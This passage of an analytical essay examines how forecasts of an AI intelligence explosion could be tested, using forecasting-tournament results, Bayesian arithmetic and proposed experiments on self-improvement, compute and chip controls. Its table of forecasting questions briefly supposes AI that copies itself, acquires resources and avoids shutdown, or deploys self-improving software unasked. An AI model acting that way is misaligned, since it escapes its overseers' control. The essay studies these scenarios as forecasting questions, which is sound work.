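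Another commenter objected that the two sides are not always symmetrical. No number of days without Jesus returning can refute the claim that he will return, but the claim that he never will could be refuted tomorrow. The claim that an intelligence explosion will happen "eventually" is like the first claim. Kokotajlo answered that each day without a return is slight evidence against one.

How much the absence of an intelligence explosion counts against a person's prediction of one depends on when they expect it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that one will ever happen. If they think it would be equally likely to come in any of the next 20 years, five years without one should lower that chance to 43%. If they think it would be equally likely to come in any of the next thousand years, the chance falls only to 49.9%. Hardly any amount of waiting can therefore test the prediction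 if the person gives no dates.

Sceptics should also make specific predictions. Barnett and colleagues predict an intermediate period in which people can find and fix problems, and they would be wrong if AI went from easily controlled to uncontrollable without one. But they don't say how long the period would last, so someone who expects a three-year takeoff might agree with them. Erdil later stated his view much more clearly by giving a probability for an explosion before 2029.

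### A search for questions that would change minds

When rival theories predict much the same things for years, people tend to judge them by what they already believed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters spent four months discussing threats to humanity. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither group changed the other's views much, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

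Some readers suspected that the two sides had not engaged seriously enough. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a more intensive follow-up in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The main question was whether AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100, so takeoff speed came up only as part of a larger disagreement.

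The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group to summarise each other's views and look for questions that would change their minds. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas, mostly about events before 2030. Participants then gave quick forecasts on 33 questions and spent about an hour on each of four. They estimated how likely each event was and how worried they would be if it happened.

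The sceptical and concerned participants barely converged. The median sceptic's estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned estimate fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main reason they still disagreed.

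The table gives median answers to some of the questions, with the concerned group first in each pair.

| Event | Chance that it happens | Risk of catastrophe if it does |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% |
| By 2030, the computing power needed for the best performance in a major area of AI falls a hundredfold within a month | 15% / 2% | 32% / 0.3% |
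| By 2030, an AI writes and deploys software better at writing AI software, without being asked | 10% / 2% | 30% / 0.21% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.1% |
| World output grows by more than 15% in some year before 2070 | 43% / 2% | 26% / 0.5% |

The question about METR was expected to narrow the gap between the groups more than any other, but only by about 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a sceptic and a concerned participant who were 22.7 percentage points apart. If METR found these abilities, the two would be about 30 points apart, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly at all. If it did not, they would be about 19 points apart. Weighting each result by how likely the two thought it was gives an expected gap of 21.5 points.

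This is partly because a person's present estimate must equal the average of their possible future estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, for example, cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%. A very confident person should therefore expect most evidence to change their estimate little, but should still change their mind a great deal if something they considered nearly impossible happens.

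The hundredfold fall in computing power is the item on the list closest to a sudden takeoff, and both groups tended to see it as a sign that AI could improve itself. Yet it would raise the median sceptic's estimate only to 0.3%. Many sceptics doubted that AI would want to kill everyone or be able to, so even strong evidence of a fast takeoff would leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

The groups did disagree about speed, however. Both thought AI would probably surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics expected robotics to progress slowly, some important tasks to keep needing people, and society to adopt AI gradually.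 These answers count against the view that the main dispute is over how capable AI will eventually become.

Their background beliefs help explain why. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven others to extinction. Sceptics thought that many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, but one concerned participant thought that many would have to go right for it to survive. The concerned group also put more trust in long theoretical arguments. No single observation before 2030 is likely to settle which starting point is better.

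For each group, the most informative question about the years before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would respond to a change of mind among other superforecasters, and the concerned group to one among well-known alignment researchers. This may be sensible, because people we trust would presumably have a good reason for changing their minds, but it doesn't identify that reason. The median sceptic would not respond at all if the alignment researchers changed their minds.

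Participants also disagreed about what some events would mean. Ten of the 22 thought that a year of 15% growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some took such growth as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was coming. If the two sides don't agree in advance on what such growth would show, both could cite it as support.

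The study was small, and the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly. Participants spent only about ten minutes on most questions. Their failure to find a question that would close the gap is therefore weak evidence that none exists, especially for takeoff speed, which was not their main subject.

### Responsible scepticism

In November 2026 the philosopher Dan Williams, in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, described his own position as "responsible AI scepticism". He doubts that AI will soon automate its own research, become superintelligent and transform the world, but he thinks sceptics have to accept how fast it has progressed. In his view, they should not deny abilities AI already has, confidently predict that progress is about to stop, or assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could reproduce.

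Williams also thinks that none of the sceptical arguments he knows of is conclusive. Sceptics should therefore allow that believers might be right, and society should take that possibility seriously in its decisions. He adds that the best of these arguments are about speed and scale. They suggest that self-improvement will be slower than believers expect, and superintelligence less powerful and more uneven, but they don't show that believers are wrong about the direction AI is heading.

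This distinction is useful, but either side could misuse it. If a believer predicted superintelligence by 2028 and it did not arrive, they cannot cite continued improvement in AI as evidence that they were right about takeoff, because almost any progress is consistent with a claim about direction. Likewise, a sceptic who predicts only that progress will be "slower" or "more gradual" should say how much slower.

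Williams starts from the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. This justifies starting with a low estimate, but not keeping it regardless of the evidence. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of the Olympiad gold medal it won in 2025. Suppose a sceptic gives a fast takeoff a 1% chance, then sees seven independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if a fast takeoff is coming as if it is not. The sceptic should then raise the estimate to about 56%.

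## Future observations that would count against an explosion

Most of the evidence that could settle the dispute does not exist yet, because people still do an essential part of AI research. Some forecasters expect this to change soon. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in Import AI (2026) that there was at least a 60% chance that AI research would be done with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo told Patel that full automation was slightly more likely than not in 2027. If people are still doing the research in 2030, these dates will look too early, but we will have learned little about what happens after automation.

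The table lists observations that would bear on that question. Its ratings assume that the measurements are good and that nobody has deliberately slowed the work.

| Observation | Premise in trouble | Version it hurts most | Likely strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does all the research at a leading company for two years, and research gets no faster | Gains in research ability outpace the rising difficulty of new ideas, or no other input holds research back | Sudden jump, then the software loop | Very strong |
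| AI research labour grows a hundredfold a year while progress keeps its old pace | The same two | Software loop | Strong |
| Software progress stops when a company's computing power stops growing | No other input holds research back | Software loop on existing chips | Strong, but weak against slower loops that include chip-making |
| Each new AI is better than the last at most tasks, but no better at improving AI | Gains in research ability outpace rising difficulty | Every version that relies on self-improvement | Strong after several generations |
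| AI far surpasses people at AI research but not in other fields | The process runs on until AI is far beyond human level | Software loop | Moderate at first, strong after several years |
| AI does all AI research while world output still grows by about 3% a year | None of the five | Christiano's economy-wide acceleration | Fairly strong, but no evidence against a sudden jump |

### How long to wait

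Suppose everyone agrees on the date when AI took over all the research at a leading company. People who expect an explosion give an 80% chance that research speed will double again within a year, and skeptics give 20%. If a year passes without a doubling, an observer who started out thinking the two views equally likely lowers the probability of the explosion view from 50% to (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8), or 20%. If speed doubles, the observer raises it to 80%.

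A defender might now say, perhaps correctly, that the process needs one more year, but the original forecast should have allowed for that. The table compares two forecasts that a believer could have made at the start. Under the rival view, a doubling has a 20% chance of coming in the first year and a 15% chance in the second.

| Believer's forecast | Belief in an explosion if speed doubles in year 1 | If there is no doubling after one year | After two years |
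|---|---|---|---|
| 80% in year 1, 10% in year 2 | 80% | 20% | 13% |
| 50% in year 1, 30% in year 2 | 71% | 38% | 24% |

The more patient believer loses less after a quiet first year, but would also have gained less from a quick success. Someone who forecast 80% and switches to the patient forecast after the quiet year claims 38% when only 20% is justified. The simplest way to prevent this switch is to publish a probability for each year before the first one begins.

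Disagreement about the starting date also weakens the test. If the observer is only 70% sure that AI really had taken over, and both views give a 20% chance of a doubling if it hadn't, a quiet year lowers the probability of the explosion view to 32% instead of 20%. One possible measure of whether AI has taken over comes from Anthropic. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) says the company reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research work as of August, up from under 1% in February. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Todd extrapolated these figures to near-full automation by the end of 2027. But an AI can lead a project while depending on people to step in when it fails. A company could check this by keeping people away from some projects for a month. If those projects slowed down, the AI had not fully taken over.

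### Patel's prediction

Few people who expect an explosion have predicted a specific ability, date and rate of progress, but Patel came close in November 2026. He wrote that AI as good as the best humans at AI research was at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months. He expected AI at least as good as the best experts in every field to follow by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he added that AI that could do AI research this well would make as much progress in a year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

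GPT-3 came out in 2020 and GPT-6 in 2026, so Patel is predicting about six years' progress in one. Computing power also increased enormously over those six years. If that increase supplied half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at the same pace, it would contribute half a year's progress in the year after automation. Software would have to contribute the other five and a half years' worth, which is eleven times its old rate. Two years' progress in that year, though impressive, would therefore count against Patel's forecast. He should also choose a measure of progress in advance. GPT-3 would fail almost every question on a test hard enough to challenge GPT-6, so any comparison has to link several tests of different difficulty.

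Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objected that AI can improve only on measures that somebody has defined, and that defining measures it can't cheat on is most of the work. Patel answered that AI research already has good measures, such as how accurately a model predicts text it has not seen. He also suggested timing how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, and testing whether one trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He added that improvements in learning methods tend to carry over to other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it later proved good at generating text and images.

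This answer is reasonable, and it also implies what would count against Patel's view. He says that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. If AI raises the scores he named for several years and still can't do jobs like video editing, then progress on measurable tasks does not lead to general ability. There is already a little evidence of this. GPT-6 Astra learned most levels of ARC-AGI-3's games in fewer actions than the typical successful player, yet it is far from generally capable. Those games are much simpler than commercial ones, so Patel can fairly ask for a harder version, but he should say which one.

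Ho and Whitfill (2025) wrote for Epoch AI, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, that a software explosion would look less likely if most software progress turned out to come from better data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* raises a similar possibility. A later study, which Patel helped fund, compared data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the improvement in the first stage of training than better designs did, which is evidence that Ho and Whitfill's condition holds.

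Patel doesn't think this hurts his case, because the data improved mainly through better filtering and generation of artificial text. AI researchers do this work without expert knowledge of other fields, so AI could do it too. He may be right, and a company could test this by limiting its AI researchers to a fixed stock of human writing. If their filtering and artificial text stopped producing gains after a round or two, data would be the input limiting the loop.

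### More labour or no new chips

AI research labour already seems to be growing very fast. Patel cites figures from OpenAI showing that the tenth of its researchers who use AI most increased their use of coding agents from around $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 a day by the end of August. Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* predicts a much larger increase, with a leading laboratory going from a few hundred researchers to the equivalent of more than 100,000 times as many.

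If labour grew a hundredfold a year for two years while software efficiency still only tripled each year, the returns parameter would be about 0.24, far below the value of 1 that acceleration requires. A defender of the fast-takeoff argument could reply that most of the extra labour was wasted, for example if researchers left agents running on pointless tasks. Spending is therefore a poor measure of labour. A better measure would be an estimate of how many hours skilled people would need to do the same useful work.

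If computing power stopped growing, the size of the resulting slowdown would give a sharper test. Suppose software and training compute each supplied half of the old pace of progress, and faster software improvement has since doubled the total pace. Software now supplies 1.5 times the old pace, and compute still supplies 0.5. Without growth in compute, progress would fall from 2 to 1.5 times the old pace even if software research were completely unaffected, so that fall would not be evidence against a software explosion. A fall to 0.5 would be, because software would then be improving no faster than it did before AI helped.

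A company could run this test while still buying chips, by giving one team of AI researchers a fixed set of chips and seeing whether the team kept making discoveries. Ho and Whitfill recommend such experiments, and also tests of whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. They admit that only an organisation able to afford a very large training run can check the algorithms properly, so the AI companies would have to do it themselves or give outsiders access.

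### Gains across generations

An AI can get better at its work without getting better at improving AI. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of research on self-improving agents, distinguishes an agent from its "improver", the process that proposes changes, tests them and decides which to keep. An improver that follows a fixed procedure may produce a series of better agents without getting better at finding improvements. Changes can also interfere with one another, and an improver that relies on a faulty measure of success can accumulate errors over successive rounds.

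To test whether AI is getting better at AI research, a company could have several generations of AI each try to improve the same older model, with a month and the same number of chips. If the first generation raised the model's score by 10 points, the second by 13 and the third by 17, their research skill would be growing. Gains of 10, 10.5 and 10.6 points would suggest that it had almost stopped growing, even if the newer generations were much better at mathematics or programming. The company would have to keep recent discoveries out of the newer models' training data, because otherwise those models could copy published improvements.

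Passing this test would not be enough for an explosion. Improving an old model is easier than improving the best current one, because the remaining ideas for the best model are harder to find. So the company should also record how much each generation improves on its immediate predecessor, and how long that takes. If the improvements stay the same size and the time stops shrinking, progress is steady. Ord points out that the time between generations differs from the time AI takes to double in ability. The doubling time can fall just because each generation brings a bigger improvement, so companies would have to report both measurements.

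### Deliberate slowing

Laws and company policies could spoil many of these tests. Ord lists possible restrictions on self-improving AI, including monthly limits on capability gains and compulsory pauses at certain capability levels. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #197* that Amodei's proposals for legislation came with steps Anthropic had already taken on its own.

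If a generation takes 90 days to build and a law then requires a 90-day wait, a company can complete only two generations a year instead of four. A company whose research had become twice as fast would appear to be working at its old pace. A believer could fairly cite the law to explain why the expected doubling had not appeared. But the same law would not explain why a forecast of six years' progress had produced only one, since halving the number of generations should still leave roughly three. (It could explain somewhat more if the gains compound.)

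The excuse is also more credible if outsiders can verify it. They can check the date and text of a law, but a company that says afterwards that it chose to hold back may be hiding disappointing results. A year without an explosion under strict limits should not count in favour of sceptics either, because both sides would have expected it. Comparisons between generations would still be useful, since a compulsory wait does not change how much each AI can improve the next during the time it is allowed to work.

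### Secret models and saturated tests

An explosion could begin without the public noticing. The acceleration at Anthropic was much clearer once METR counted the company's unreleased models. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's estimate that AI companies can run their models with roughly 10,000 times more computing power than outsiders use.

A few months without public signs of an explosion are very weak evidence against one, because a company could be keeping it secret. Secrecy becomes a less plausible explanation after two or three years, since a company far ahead of its rivals would have strong reasons to use or sell what it had built. Anyone who expects companies to hide an explosion for longer should say so now and explain how others would eventually find out. Inspectors inside the companies could help if they are allowed to publish their main evidence, which METR often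 could not do. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that the US Congress use its legal powers to demand the information from Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea.

Saturated tests can also make AI progress look slower than it is. Mohamed El Louadi, a management researcher at the University of Tunis, argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) that returns on AI research were diminishing. He noted that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But the best models were already answering most of the questions correctly, so their scores had little room to rise. Kinniment and colleagues face the same difficulty with much harder tests. Before using a slowdown in test scores as evidence, people should check that the test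 still had plenty of questions that AI could not answer.

### Chip controls as a natural experiment

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. This looks like a natural experiment in how much AI progress depends on computing power. If Chinese laboratories kept up with American ones on far fewer chips, that would suggest that a shortage of computing power need not stop a software explosion. If they fell steadily behind, the shortage would seem a more serious obstacle.

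Neither result would be easy to interpret. Chinese laboratories might keep up without making many discoveries of their own, because they can read American research, train their models on the output of American ones and rent chips in other countries. They might also fall behind even if their ideas are just as good, because a company with fewer chips has to train smaller models. And because running AI researchers takes chips too, the controls reduce research labour and experiments together, while the dispute is about whether abundant research labour can make up for a lack of experiments.

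A better comparison would measure how much ability laboratories get from a given amount of computing power, counting only methods they invented first. If Chinese laboratories found such methods as often as American ones for several years after the chip export controls became stricter, that would be evidence against a compute bottleneck. If their rate of discovery fell soon after a tightening and recovered when they obtained more chips, that would be evidence against a software explosion. Until AI does most of the research in both countries, though, either result would mainly be evidence about human researchers with AI assistants.

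### Observations that should move sceptics

El Louadi wrote in November 2025 that AI progress had shown no point of acceleration, and that this was a reason for more scepticism. A year later, METR reported an acceleration at Anthropic. By his own reasoning he should now be somewhat less sceptical, though one speed-up is much less than an explosion. He also wrote that no leading AI had ever proposed, tested and put to use a fundamentally new design for AI. If an AI does this without being given the idea, another of his main arguments will no longer hold.

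Inventing the transformer may be an easier test for an AI than it sounds. According to Patel, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier than they did, because other researchers had already seen how useful its central idea was. Someone could train a model only on work published before 2015 and see whether it arrives at the transformer. If it did, sceptics could no longer say that AI only carries out ideas that people supply.

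Other sceptics accept that AI speeds up research, so a speed-up alone would not count against them. Nathan Lambert's *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026) argues that self-improvement is real but will not lead to a fast takeoff. He expected a year or more of rapid progress, so rapid progress in early 2027 would not contradict him, but research that was still getting faster in 2029 would. Naam thinks the feedback loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. He should change his mind if Anthropic's pace doubles twice more while its staff and computing power grow no faster than before. One more doubling should change his mind less, since even a weak loop could produce it.

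Erdil told Patel that a software explosion would mean AI using a fixed pool of chips, and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data, to make about ten years' progress in six months. He gives this only a 10% to 20% chance of happening in the next three years. He also expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed, so Kokotajlo couldn't cite those achievements as evidence against him. But even three or four years' progress in six months, on chips a company already had, should make Erdil much less confident that an explosion is unlikely.
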